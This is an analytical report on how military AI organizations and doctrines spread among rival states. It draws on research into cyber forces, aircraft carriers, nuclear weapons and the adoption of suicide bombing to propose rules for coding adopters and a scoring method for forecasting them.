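# How Military AI Organizations and Doctrines Spread Among Rival States

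## Deciding what counts as a military AI organization and as its spread

A military AI organization is a standing body within a state's armed forces whose main task is to develop, direct or use systems that run on artificial intelligence or act with some autonomy. Some are small staff offices that write policy and buy software, while others command units in the field. A state can go further and found a separate service, equal in rank to its army or navy. Rivals and allies alike watch one another create these bodies. Political scientists have for decades studied how states watch and copy one another's militaries, using battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and, more recently, military cyber commands as cases. An analyst can draw heavily on their work to predict which states will create AI bodies next, and how soon.

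Studying how military AI organizations spread starts with counting them, which requires a rule for what qualifies. Counting a policy cell of three officers the same as a command with thousands of soldiers would make the list of adopters long and nearly useless, while counting only full military services would make it too short to show any trend.

### Innovation, doctrine and diffusion

Military innovation has a fairly settled meaning in this literature, though some scholars dispute it. Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck define it as a change in the conduct of warfare designed to increase "the ability of a military community ...", according to The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022). The article's example is the aircraft carrier, a British naval invention.

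An organization counts here because of its purpose, whether or not it succeeds. Scholars disagree about whether success should matter. Blessing (2020), whose dissertation *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* built the first comprehensive database of military cyber organizations, agrees with Horowitz and Pindyck that it should not. Adam Grissom holds that an innovation must bring a large leap in effectiveness. For AI, only the looser test is workable, because nobody can yet measure how much fighting power an AI office adds, and a test of results would leave almost nothing to count. The looser test also admits offices founded mainly for show, so the coding rule has to deal with them.

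Doctrine is a military's official account of how it intends to fight. *The JWC Doctrine Development Process*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, a training establishment, gives NATO's definition as "fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions". NATO adds that doctrine has authority but requires judgement in use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* includes the same proviso and treats policy, strategy and concepts as connected to doctrine but separate from it. So a ministry's AI strategy and its list of ethical principles for AI are not doctrine, but a manual on when a brigade commander should rely on targets picked by a machine would be.

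Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among states in which one state's adoption changes the chance that others adopt, though people tend to leave out that last condition. Suppose ten defence ministries open AI offices in the year after a powerful commercial model comes out. They may be copying the first ministry to open one, or they may all be reacting to the model, in which case there is adoption but no diffusion. A forecaster needs to know which it is, because one more adopter makes the next one likelier only if the ministries are copying each other.

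On a graph over time, the number of adopters in a diffusion process tends to trace a stretched-out S. A few states move early, a crowd follows within a short span, and stragglers trickle in at the end. The simplest equation that produces this shape supposes that holdouts respond to how many adopters they can see:

new adopters per year = r × A × (N − A) / N

Here A is the number of states that have adopted, N is the number that could ever adopt, and r is how strongly adopters influence the rest. If N is 100 and r is 0.5, then with 10 adopters the equation gives 4.5 new ones a year. With 50 it gives 12.5, the maximum, and with 90 it gives 4.5 again because few states are left to adopt.

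An S-shaped adoption curve does not prove that states copied one another. If a technology gets steadily cheaper and most states are near the middle of the range in what they can afford, adoptions will cluster in the middle of the period and produce the same curve without any copying. An analyst also cannot estimate the curve's ceiling, N, from the first few adopters. With 10 adopters, doubling N from 100 to 200 raises new adoptions only from 4.5 to 4.75 a year, a difference too small to detect in any real dataset.

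### Copying a blueprint or copying an idea

Blessing complains that scholars in earlier research rarely specify what is spreading. Sometimes it is a blueprint, and Blessing calls this model diffusion. João Resende-Santos studied Latin American armies that set out to copy the Prussian-German one, which had specific features to copy: short-service conscription by local district, which built up a trained reserve; separate schooling for staff officers; and a general staff with departments for each function and wide freedom from civilian control. A historian can check which of these features each army adopted.

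Principle diffusion is the spread of a general idea that each adopter puts into practice in its own way. Chris Demchak's work on militaries that organize themselves around information technology describes an example. The principles include flexible doctrine and strategic mobility, and two armies could follow them faithfully and still look very different.

The same innovation can be defined narrowly or broadly, depending on who describes it. Emily Goldman found two models of carrier warfare between 1918 and 1945. The Americans and Japanese put carriers at the centre of the fleet and sent them out in independent groups, while the British fitted them into existing doctrine as defensive support for the battle line. Horowitz later described carrier warfare as one broad principle, the use of mobile airfields in place of big naval guns. An analyst who counted only the American and Japanese model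 would have to record Britain as a non-adopter, even though it invented the carrier. The choice of definition therefore changes the measured extent and speed of diffusion.

Model diffusion and principle diffusion also differ in when differences between states appear. Under model diffusion they appear at adoption, because a state can take the whole blueprint, take part of it or refuse it. Under principle diffusion a state either adopts the principle or doesn't, and the differences appear afterwards, as each military works out its own version. Blessing concluded that cyber forces spread as a principle, since their forms grew more varied between 2000 and 2018 as their number rose. AI bodies will probably spread the same way, at least at first, because no government has a proven design for others to copy. If they do, a forecaster who looks for exact replicas of an American or Chinese office will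 miss most of the spread.

### How Blessing defined and sorted cyber forces

Cyber forces are the nearest precedent for military AI organizations because they are recent, they concern software, and governments are secretive about them. Blessing defines a cyber force as an active-duty military organization with the capability and authority to direct and control computer network operations for strategic ends. These operations include defending one's own networks and attacking or collecting intelligence from an adversary's.

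Earlier definitions were narrower. Max Smeets required a mission to conduct offensive operations, and Piret Pernik required control over all three kinds of operations. Blessing objected that some cyber forces lack the means to attack and others lack the full range. He also objected that neither definition made clear which organizations to exclude, and he named three sorts.

Blessing excludes three kinds of organization. The first is civilian intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, because they sit outside the military chain of command and exist mainly to collect information. The second is all-reservist units, such as the cyber unit of Estonia's volunteer Defence League. Reservists need legal activation before they can act and serve only for limited periods, so they cannot hold full-time authority over operations. The third is military incident response teams, like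 those of Jordan and Moldova, which patch vulnerabilities and restore networks at the tactical level but do not pursue wider strategic aims. Blessing kept all three exclusions in the shorter, peer-reviewed version of the work, published in the proceedings of the *13th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2021), which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) organizes.

Blessing would have preferred to compare the remaining forces by their budgets, staff numbers and weapons, but governments keep much of that information secret. Counting cyber weapons is also a poor measure, because a weapon stops working once the victim patches the flaw it exploits. He instead used two features that outsiders can usually see.

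One is the organizational model. In a *branch* model a support arm, such as signals or military intelligence, holds the authority. In a *service* model a single combat service holds it, and in a *joint* model two or more services share it. (Blessing's use of "branch" is awkward, because in everyday speech the army and navy are themselves branches of the armed forces. Here the word means a support arm.)

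The other feature is the scale of command. A *subordinated* force is an existing command or unit that takes on cyber work with little change, as Israel's Unit 8200 did within military intelligence. A *sub-unified* force is a new, specialized organization that answers to a larger command, as US Cyber Command did under US Strategic Command from 2010 to 2017. A *unified* force reports directly to the top of the defence establishment, as US Cyber Command has done since 2017.

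Three models and three scales make nine types. The examples below come from Blessing's data, which stop in 2018.

| | Subordinated | Sub-unified | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Branch** | Israel: Unit 8200 | Finland: Cyber Defence Division | Norway: Cyber Defence Force |
| **Service** | Philippines: army Signals Corps | Brazil: Cyber Defence Command, under the army | Germany: Cyber and Information Domain Service |
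| **Joint** | France: Cyber Defence Cell, 2011–2015 | United States: Cyber Command, 2010–2017 | United States: Cyber Command, from 2017 |

Blessing sorted states' moves around this table into five stages. In pre-adoption, a military has no cyber force. In introduction, it creates its first force of any kind short of a unified one. In modification, it changes its organizational model. In expansion, its force rises from subordinated to sub-unified within the same model. In full implementation, it establishes a unified command.

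The United States went through all five stages. It set up a joint task force for network defence in late 1998 under a logistical agency (introduction), then placed it under a combatant command in 2001, which turned a branch model into a joint one (modification). It created Cyber Command in 2010 (expansion) and made it a unified command in 2017. Estonia skipped the middle stages, going directly from a small unit inside a signals battalion, which it had from 2009, to a unified Cyber Command in 2018.

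These stages track a unit's place on the organization chart, which is at best a rough guide to its strength. Unit 8200, by most accounts one of the most capable units of its kind in the world, stays in the introduction stage of Blessing's scheme because it has always answered to a larger directorate. A new unified command with a few hundred half-trained staff would count as fully implemented. The scheme is tolerable for studying how organizations spread, but reading its stages as a ranking of military power would be a serious mistake.

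### Three rungs for AI

Blessing's definition needs adjusting for AI because it requires authority to direct operations, which an AI body may lack. Its staff may set standards, manage data and fund prototypes while other organizations command the combat forces. Under Blessing's definition, a state with only such an office has adopted nothing. But this kind of office is the cheapest first step a government can take and probably the most common, so a forecast that ignored it would date the start of the spread too late. This report therefore uses a scale with three levels.

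A **coordinating office** is a staff body that makes policy, manages data or buys AI systems for the armed forces but commands no units. It has no counterpart among the nine cyber types.

A body counts as an **operational command** if it has the authority to order people or machines to carry out missions. It can rank as low as a subordinated unit or as high as a unified command, so the category includes nearly all of Blessing's types.

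A **separate service** has the same status as the army or navy, as Germany's cyber service does. It normally recruits, trains and equips its own people, which American officials call force generation. *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts that work at the centre of its proposal for a new American service. A joint command instead borrows most of its staff from the existing services for a few years at a time.

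A state's rung is the highest that any of its bodies reaches. Blessing used much the same rule when several units shared the cyber mission. In Denmark, an army electronic warfare company was the country's cyber force from 2009. In 2012 a new unit appeared under the defence intelligence service, closer to the minister, and Blessing switched Denmark's entry to it although the army company carried on working. His data therefore record a replacement, when Denmark had added a second unit. For AI it is safer to record every body as well as the state's rung.

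Blessing's exclusions need adjusting as well. Reserve units remain excluded for the reasons he gave, as do civilian research agencies, universities and companies. A coordinating office inside a defence ministry should count even when most of its staff are civilians, because such offices often sit in ministries. Blessing also counted temporary task forces, and the American cyber effort consisted almost entirely of them until 2010. But a military AI organization has to be a standing body, so a task force with a fixed end date should appear only in the notes until the government makes it permanent or gives its job to a permanent successor.

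The word "adopted" means little unless the level of organization is specified. A forecast that forty states will have adopted military AI organizations by 2030 could be too cautious if it counts coordinating offices, but far too high if it counts only separate services.

### Announced, established, staffed, operational

Governments announce more than they build. Each body therefore gets four entries, each with its own date or a blank.

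| Status | Evidence the coder needs | Usual trap |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister, president or official strategy commits to the body in public | Plans lapse quietly |
| Legally established | A law, decree or ministerial order creates it and names its parent | The body may exist only on paper |
| Staffed | A named head has taken up the post, with personnel and a budget | Staff may go on doing their old jobs under a new sign |
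| Operational | The military declares initial operating capability, or other evidence shows the body at work | Militaries grade themselves |

The entries will not always fill in order. A secret unit can be at work for years before any decree mentions it.

Blessing dated each cyber force from its initial operating capability, when a military declares a new unit ready for its first real tasks. He asked for an official source that named the organization and its cyber role, plus two non-government sources to confirm it. Where official sources were missing or thin, he asked for three different types of source from a list that included think-tank reports and interviews. Both rules are sensible, but a think tank, a newspaper and a journal article can all rely on the same press release, so coders should check whether they do. He excluded cyber initiatives that he could not document to this standard,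 including plans that Armenia, Georgia and Morocco had only announced.

Whether a command is counted from its announcement or from the day it starts operating can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a president announces an AI command in March, parliament passes the law in September, a commander and staff start work the following February, and the command runs its first exercise that November, twenty months after the announcement. If every state took that long and the number of commands worldwide doubled every two years, a list of announcements would be nearly 1.8 times as long as a list of working commands on any given day, even if every announced command were eventually built. Real gaps vary. Germany announced its cyber service before June 2016 and had it at initial operating capability by April 2017, while NATO's plan for a cyber command, public by 2018, had a target date of 2023.

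Operational dates are the right ones for estimating how fast capability spreads. Announcement dates may matter more for studying copying, because a rival's general staff reacts to what it hears without waiting for the first exercise. An analyst studying both questions needs both dates.

### Where the coding goes wrong

Name changes cause the most trivial errors and possibly the most frequent. Between 2001 and 2010, the United States ran military cyber operations through three successive joint bodies with different names. A coder working from press releases would have logged three new organizations, but Blessing treats them as one subordinated joint structure. In 2022, the United States similarly folded its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. An organization can also change without being renamed, as US Cyber Command did in 2017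 when it moved up a full scale of command. Coders should therefore ignore the name and check whether the parent, mission or authority changed.

Founding dates can also mislead when an old unit takes up new work. Blessing's table of types lists Unit 8200 from the 1950s, when Israel founded it as an electronic intelligence unit, long before there were computer networks to attack. If a signals regiment takes up AI in 2025, a list of military AI organizations should date it from 2025.

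Secret units distort the count more because they bias it in one direction. Blessing could not find enough public information to code Pakistan's cyber capabilities or Cuba's Cyber Command. His yearly totals divide states only into those with a cyber force and those without, so a state he could not code ends up among those without. The same practice applied to AI would make open governments look like early adopters and closed ones like late adopters, and an analyst might then wrongly conclude that autocracies copy democracies. A dataset needs at least a separate code for "unknown." It should also record the date a secret unit was disclosed in its own column, since several disclosures in one year would otherwise look like a burst of adoption. Specialists on cyber forces still have trouble with definitions and data, and a later handbook chapter by Blessing, summarized in the Potomac Institute's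 *Cyber Forces*, opens with these problems.

Drone branches are harder to classify because their use of AI can change over time. Ukraine founded a separate service for unmanned systems in 2024, but that alone does not make it an AI service, since a drone that a soldier steers by video link need not contain any AI. A drone service counts as an AI service only once official documents or good reporting show that AI-enabled or autonomous systems have become its main task. That could happen without a new name or decree, simply because the drones' software improves. The coder therefore has to review such services every year and accept an approximate date for the change.

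Countries may also differ on whether AI work belongs in their cyber forces. FDD would keep emerging technologies such as AI outside the core mission of its proposed cyber force, along with running the Pentagon's own networks. Another government could just as reasonably put its AI specialists in its cyber command, alongside people who already understand software. A search for "artificial intelligence" in the titles of military organizations would find an AI body in the first country but not the second, even if both employed the same number of people on the same work. Coding the smallest standing unit whose main task is AI, at the level that matches its own authority, and leaving out the surrounding cyber force would avoid this problem.

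## Using past innovations to estimate who can adopt

A list of adopters doesn't show which other states could adopt. The usual starting point for estimating this is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz developed to explain why some military innovations spread widely and others hardly at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He tested the idea on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, the all-big-gun battleship and suicide bombing by terrorist groups. The evidence on money is fairly good, but the evidence on organizations is much weaker, and organizational change is the part analysts most need help with.

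The theory covers only major innovations, which are large changes in the conduct of war that matter to the leading militaries. Other states begin to respond at what Horowitz calls the *demonstration point*, when a first mover's actions make the innovation's potential reasonably clear to everyone. The demonstration point for the atomic bomb was Hiroshima. Other innovations have no such obvious date, and the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's work doubts that aircraft carriers had a single demonstration point, since they kept changing.

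### Money and the ability to change

Financial intensity is the effort a state must make to pay for an innovation. Horowitz measures it mainly by the cost of each unit of hardware, and then considers whether the technology has civilian uses. Companies pay part of the cost of developing technologies that do and sell the results to anyone, while defence budgets pay the full cost of those that don't, such as stealth.

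Unit cost is easy to look up, but what a state can afford depends partly on how much it chooses to spend on its military. The Yale reviewer notes that states typically spend between 1 and 10 percent of GDP on their militaries, so one country's military budget can be ten times that of another with the same size economy. Horowitz's theory does not explain why one state chooses to spend more than the other.

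Organizational capital is harder to pin down. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets" and borrows the idea from research on firms, where analysts can estimate it by subtracting a company's physical assets from its stock market value. Armies have no share price, so he uses three indicators instead:

- **Critical task focus** is how narrowly a military defines its job. Horowitz codes it from internal documents. The US Army in Vietnam treated overwhelming firepower as the job itself, and that made it slow to take up counterinsurgency.
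- **Experimentation** is how much a military spends on trying out disruptive methods. Horowitz codes it from budgets.
- **Organizational age** is the number of years since a regime change or a defeat in a major war. The reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson: old institutions fill up with people who can block change, and a catastrophe clears them out. On this measure the German military of 1939 was at most 21 years old, counting from the defeat of 1918, while Britain's had gone well over a century without either kind of shock.

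Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires from how much the first mover had. This method is rough because the first mover could have had a good deal more than the minimum, in which case more states could adopt than the theory implies.

Horowitz's later *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) restates the organizational test in terms that outsiders can apply more easily. The two questions are whether the innovation disrupts what the military sees as its critical task, and whether it threatens the status of the people who run the organization, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Outsiders can often answer both from public sources, while internal documents may stay closed for decades.

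The Yale reviewer also worries that, because organizational capital is vague, analysts may reason in a circle, calling a military flexible because it adopted an innovation and rigid because it didn't. Horowitz recognizes this danger in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, the 2010 article version of his terrorism case. He says that analysts need a measure of capacity from just before the innovation appears, but his own measure in the article does not meet this standard.

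### What each combination predicts

Military innovations spread more slowly, and to fewer states, when they require more money or more organizational change. High costs favour rich powers and reinforce the existing ranking of states. The need for major organizational change can hurt those same powers, because their bureaucracies have the most to lose from it. It also lets the first state to adapt keep its lead for longer.

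| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Predicted spread | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very slow, very few adopters | The first mover, for a long time |
| High | Low | Slow, limited mostly to rich states | Existing great powers |
| Low | High | Uneven, with flexible actors adopting early and established ones late | Small or new actors |
| Low | Low | Fast and wide | Nobody for long |

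Horowitz chose cases to cover a wide range, but none falls in the bottom row, so an analyst who thinks a new technology is both cheap and easy to absorb can rely only on the theory's logic.

A state that cannot adopt an innovation can counter it with a weapon or tactic that defeats it, ally with the leading power or with others against that power, or become neutral and leave the contest. An alliance limits the state's freedom of action, but an ally may share technology and know-how, so a state that first relies on an adopter for protection can later become an adopter itself.

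Horowitz separates a state's capacity from its interests. The theory is meant to explain who can adopt, and an analyst has to add threats, geography, domestic politics and what the state knows about the innovation. The Yale reviewer objects that governments can see their own limits in advance. A government that knows it cannot pay for a carrier never orders one, so any dataset that records only "adopted" or "did not adopt" groups it with countries that could easily have paid but saw no need.

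### How the four cases turned out

The ratings below are Horowitz's. The adopter counts depend on where one sets the bar, and for carriers that choice decides nearly everything.

| Innovation | Money | Organization | Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Japan and the United States by 1941; on the strictest definition, only the United States since 1945 |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Ten states between 1945 and 2006, counting Israel and South Africa |
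| All-big-gun battle fleet | Medium | Medium | Eleven navies, roughly, between 1906 and 1914 |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | 41 of the 233 terrorist groups in Horowitz's sample, 1982–2006 |

Britain's failure to build its fleet around carriers, as Japan and the United States did, best illustrates the organizational argument. Britain had the technology, but the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships.

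Carriers were, and still are, very expensive, so most navies looked for alternatives. The newest American carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*, cost about $13 billion to build, not counting its aircraft. Submarines and anti-ship missiles became far more popular than attempts to copy American carrier warfare, according to a finding by Horowitz that Albert Chavez quotes in his review of the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly. According to a summary of the book in the Emirati magazine Al Jundi, the Soviet Union had money and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, yet it never built a comparable carrier. Horowitz blames part of that failure on the Soviet Navy's organization.

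The weak point is the definition of successful adoption. As the Yale reviewer reads him, Horowitz requires something close to a full American carrier group, with a supercarrier and escorts, which leaves the United States as the only adopter. France flies jets from the *Charles de Gaulle* using catapults and surely deserves some credit. China commissioned the *Fujian*, its third carrier and its first with electromagnetic catapults, in November 2025, thirteen years after its first carrier entered service. The reviewer suggests measuring adoption by degree, which seems clearly right for carriers because a yes-or-no code hides this progress.

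**Nuclear weapons.** The wartime American project cost about $2 billion at the time. After Hiroshima, nine more states built a bomb over the next 61 years. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested one by 1964. Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea came later, though Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. Horowitz predicts this kind of slow spread, led by major powers, for expensive innovations. A bomb also requires fairly little of a military organization, since even a crude one is a powerful threat.

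Horowitz expects nuclear programmes to become cheaper as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, and he notes that a state can build one up gradually. Both points help explain the later adopters, but they do not fully explain North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006 despite having one of the world's poorest economies.

The theory also does a poor job of separating nuclear states from the many rich countries without nuclear weapons. Horowitz's explanation is that states with the capacity often chose the protection of the United States and paid through alliance obligations. That is plausible. But it is an explanation about what states wanted, and the Yale reviewer uses South Korea, which abandoned its programme under American protection, to argue that a theory of capacity alone cannot account for nuclear proliferation. (Treaties added a further brake.)

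**The battle fleet.** Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 with a main battery of big guns of a single calibre, and cost a little under £1.8 million. Germany had an equivalent in 1909 and the United States in 1910. By the end of 1914 about ten other navies had ships of this kind, including those of Brazil and Argentina, which bought theirs from foreign shipyards. These ships spread many times faster than nuclear weapons, as expected from the ratings.

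Horowitz finds that *Dreadnought* hurt Britain, the leading naval power, by making older battleships look obsolete, which cost its large existing fleet much of its value. The new ship put Germany behind at first, but Germany had fewer old ships to replace and later gained on Britain. This case is relevant when the state with the most old equipment announces something that devalues it.

A "medium" rating is hard to test, though, because almost any moderate pace of spread would have fitted it. Navies also acquired ships faster than the skill to use them. The crews of Brazil's two new dreadnoughts mutinied over flogging in November 1910, within months of the ships' arrival, so a count of ships overstates how many navies had adopted the new way of fighting.

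**Suicide bombing** provides most of the support for the organizational part of the theory. It is the only one of the four cases in which money hardly matters, since Horowitz cites a hardware cost of about $150 per bomb. The difficulty is that a group has to recruit differently, drop much of its training in how to escape capture, persuade members to kill themselves, and accept losing what those members knew. Several of the best-known older groups, including the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) and the Basque group ETA, never made these changes. The PIRA judged its operations partly by whether its own members came back safely.

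Horowitz treats Hezbollah's attacks in Lebanon in 1982 and 1983 as the first use of the tactic. He narrowed a database of 823 terrorist groups to the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, and found 41 adopters. His table of dates shows twelve groups adopting between 1982 and 1999 and twenty-seven between 2002 and mid-2006, a pattern that looks like the steep middle of an S-curve.

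He ran a logistic regression, a method for estimating how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. In the simplest version,

odds of adoption ∝ e^(−0.066 × organizational age)

so each extra year of age lowers the odds by about 6 percent, and ten extra years cut them nearly in half. Adding religion changes the picture. A religiously motivated group in its first five years had a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting. By year fifteen the chance was 27 percent, and by year twenty-two it was 15 percent. For groups without a religious motive the chance stayed below 10 percent at every age, and the effect of age was not statistically significant.

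Horowitz attributes the difference to networks. Religious groups could learn from one another, as when Al Qaeda sent operatives to study with Hezbollah before the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa. In his account, flexibility matters only for groups that also have access to the know-how. This refinement is sensible, but it means that age alone predicted little outside those networks.

### Is age a good measure of flexibility?

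Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed the terrorism data in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case fails to support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) answered him point by point in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. The Gillis do not deny that organizations matter, and in separate work they argue that organizational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare, but they deny that the terrorism data show that organizations matter.

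The Gillis first argue that Horowitz picked the wrong indicator. Clayton Christensen, the business scholar whose term "disruptive innovation" Horowitz uses, wrote about large firms failing to change, and gave examples of old firms that succeeded and young ones that did not. So the Gillis sorted terrorist groups into four size bands, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. If big organizations are rigid, bigger groups should adopt less often. They found that size either had no effect or made adoption more likely.

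Horowitz replied that his theory draws on a wider body of management research, especially Rebecca Henderson's study of firms that made equipment for printing computer chips, and that nothing in it links size to suicide bombing. He also objected that the size bands were too broad, since one included groups of both 100 and 1,000. The Gillis answered the first point well by citing a footnote in Horowitz's own article, which says that size may reduce the adoption of disruptive innovations and that only the data were lacking. Henderson also writes about "large established firms." The Gillis conceded that the bands' cut-off points could affect the results, but Horowitz's own reworking also found that size had no effect or a positive one.

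The Gillis make a fair case that size follows more directly from the management literature than age does, but in their own evidence size does not predict adoption in the way the theory requires. An analyst who replaces age with size would therefore have a better-justified measure but would not forecast adoption any more accurately.

Their objection to how Horowitz calculated age is more serious. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group founded in 1983 that lasted one year therefore gets an age of 23, and a group founded in 2005 gets an age of 1. The variable measures how recently a group was founded, not how bureaucratic it was when it had to decide whether to adopt the tactic. Of the 41 adopters, 18 appeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those groups may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, but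 they may equally have formed to use it, at a time when it was already widely known.

Horowitz defended the measure by restating the prediction, which he said depends on whether a group was founded before or after the innovation's debut. He reran the analysis with a new measure of age and a control for each group's last active year, and he excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis responded that a before-and-after comparison measures exposure to the tactic, which is a different mechanism from bureaucratic rigidity, and that the new tests still could not separate the two. They are right about that, since a group that formed in 1987 had seen suicide campaigns from its start, and its flexibility may have had nothing to do with whether it adopted the tactic.

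The third disagreement is over whether groups want to adopt new tactics. Horowitz assumed that all terrorist groups did, because they all faced destruction. The Gillis saw no reason to assume this and argued that groups turn to suicide attacks when their enemies are too well protected for ordinary ones. They used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army as a proxy for protection. Groups facing more heavily mechanized armies adopted suicide attacks more often, and once the Gillis included this factor, the effect of Horowitz's age variable was no longer significant at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models.

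Horowitz objected that most suicide attacks hit static targets such as police stations, where tanks are irrelevant, that the vehicle data stopped in 2001, and that strong states face more terrorism of every kind. The Gillis accepted that the proxy was imperfect, but replied that about 77 percent of suicide attacks struck security or political targets, which usually have guards. Their result also held when they used vehicle counts from 1981, before the tactic spread, and when they controlled for national wealth. Their measure is crude, but their criticism of the research design doesn't depend on it. An analyst who never measures who wanted an innovation will treat every non-adopter as unable to adopt it.

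Robert Braun and Michael Genkin offer another rival explanation in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, arguing that collectivist cultures make it easier to recruit attackers. With this many explanations for the same 41 groups, the terrorism case cannot establish that organizational flexibility decides who adopts cheap innovations. The carrier case still gives the idea some support, but it is only one case, and its support depends partly on a strict definition of adoption. The claim may still be true, but forecasters should be less confident in it than in the claim about money, and should not use organizational age as their main indicator.

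### Have modern weapons become harder to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that latecomers no longer have the advantage many scholars assume they get from skipping expensive research and imitating the leader, though they roughly did a century ago. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American fighter jets, despite reverse engineering and cyber espionage, because the complexity of weapons has grown exponentially.

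Their explanation is that a modern jet depends on many parts and programs working together, and a subtle defect in any of them can ruin a mission. In War on the Rocks, the brothers illustrate this with a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of software. Fighter software runs to millions of lines, and at that rate every million lines would contain 5,900 defects. A spy can steal the code but not the engineers' experience in finding and fixing its defects. Engines raise the same problem. The Gillis write in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a 0.1 percent chance of failure is too high for a single-engine fighter like the F-35, and they point to problems with the engine of China's J-15, an older type of naval fighter.

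If they are right, first movers keep their lead longer than people assume. *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (The Diplomat, 2019) applies this point to the balance of power in Asia. For adoption-capacity theory, the argument also implies that a weapon's price understates the barrier to adopting it, because a state may have the money but lack the necessary industry.

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in a 2019 *Correspondence* in International Security, which had published the original article. Horowitz had already given a reason not to generalize from fighter jets in his 2018 article on AI, where he argues that technologies from military research are harder to mimic, while those driven by commercial companies are likely to spread faster. On that view, the Gillis describe the end of the range where technologies are hard to mimic. This is consistent with their own brief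 for the NATO Defense College, in which they say the difficulty is greatest for ships and aircraft meant to operate against capable opponents.

The other answer is that copying can be useful even if it doesn't bring a country to the frontier. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes the Chinese military's approach as "absorptive." China puts most of its technical effort into taking in inventions from elsewhere, by buying, reverse engineering and stealing them, and by blending its defence and commercial industries. A country can do that for decades without matching the best American jet and still end up with a much stronger military. The Gillis' claim is about reaching the frontier, so it is less reassuring to an analyst who wants to know whether a rival will have something good enough to be dangerous.

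The argument about complexity applies to hardware and software that have to work under extreme conditions. Offices, command structures and training manuals have no component as hard to copy as a turbofan engine, so a government can copy an organization chart in a few months. It may then spend years discovering that it lacks the equipment or people the organization needs.

### A scoring procedure

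The procedure below keeps the parts of the theory that have withstood criticism and adds corrections that address the critics' objections. It uses a scale of 1 to 3 because the evidence does not support a finer one.

1. **Define the practice.** Describe what a military must be able to do, choose the lowest level that counts as adoption, and date the demonstration point. If there are degrees of adoption, score each degree separately.

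2. **Score the money required.** Give 1 if a small state could pay from its existing equipment budget, 2 if a middle power would have to give up something important, and 3 if only the largest spenders could manage. Take off a point if civilian industry supplies most of the technology. Add one if it depends on specialized industry that few countries have. Stay within the scale.

3. **Score the change required.** Give 1 if existing units could absorb the innovation with some extra training, 2 if it needs new units and careers, and 3 if it changes what the military thinks its main job is or demotes the people in charge.

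4. **Score each state on the same two scales.** For money, ask what the government could spend if it felt seriously threatened. For change, look at spending on experiments, how broadly official documents define the mission, and whether the military has recently carried through a comparable reform. Use a recent defeat or regime change only to break ties.

5. **Compare, without adding.** Let M and C be the state's scores for money and change, and m and c the scores the innovation requires. Then

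   margin = the smaller of (M − m) and (C − c)

A margin of zero or more means the state can probably adopt. Suppose a rich but rigid navy scores M = 3 and C = 1, and the innovation requires 2 on both. The margin is −1 because the navy falls one point short on C. Adding the scores would give 4 against a required 4 and count the navy as able to adopt, wrongly letting its money make up for its rigidity.

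6. **Score desire separately.** Consider the threats the state faces, whether its rivals have adopted, and whether an ally already offers the same protection. A state with capacity and little desire belongs in a different column from one with desire and no capacity. The second is the likelier to build a countermeasure, or to ask an ally for help.

7. **Write the scores down, date them, and then try to break them.** Raise and lower every organizational score by one point and see how many states change column. If most of them do, the forecast is resting on the weakest part of the theory and should give a wide range.

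Applying this method to past cases shows where it fails. Nuclear weapons in 1945 required scores of 3 for money and 1 for change, which the Soviet Union easily met. North Korea, with a money score of 1, fell two points short, yet it tested a bomb in 2006. The required money score may have dropped to 2 by then, and a frightened dictatorship may be able to find more money than its economy suggests. Perhaps both are true. But an analyst who makes those adjustments after the bomb test has explained nothing, so the required scores need to be reviewed every year, before the next state acts.

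## Scoring military AI on cost and organizational disruption

Horowitz applied his own theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), and eight years later an analyst can check the paper as a forecast. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a technology that improves many weapons but is not itself a weapon.

The forecast depended on his distinction between commercial and military research. If armies could use something close to the civilian product, AI would spread fast and early adopters would soon lose their advantage. If the best military systems needed their own research, the gap between the leading powers and everyone else would widen.

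Horowitz also suggested watching the cost of computing, since training an algorithm takes much more hardware than running it. Another factor was whether a military task has a civilian counterpart. Image recognition has one, because the same technique tags holiday photos and drone video, but a system that coordinates a whole battle probably doesn't. Even systems with civilian counterparts need extra protection against jamming and hacking before soldiers can rely on them.

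He expected Project Maven, the American programme for sorting drone video, to meet little organizational resistance because it threatened nobody's status. He expected trouble wherever AI would change what kind of force a military builds. His example was the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier. The US Navy passed over an armed successor and paid for a refuelling drone that supports crewed jets.

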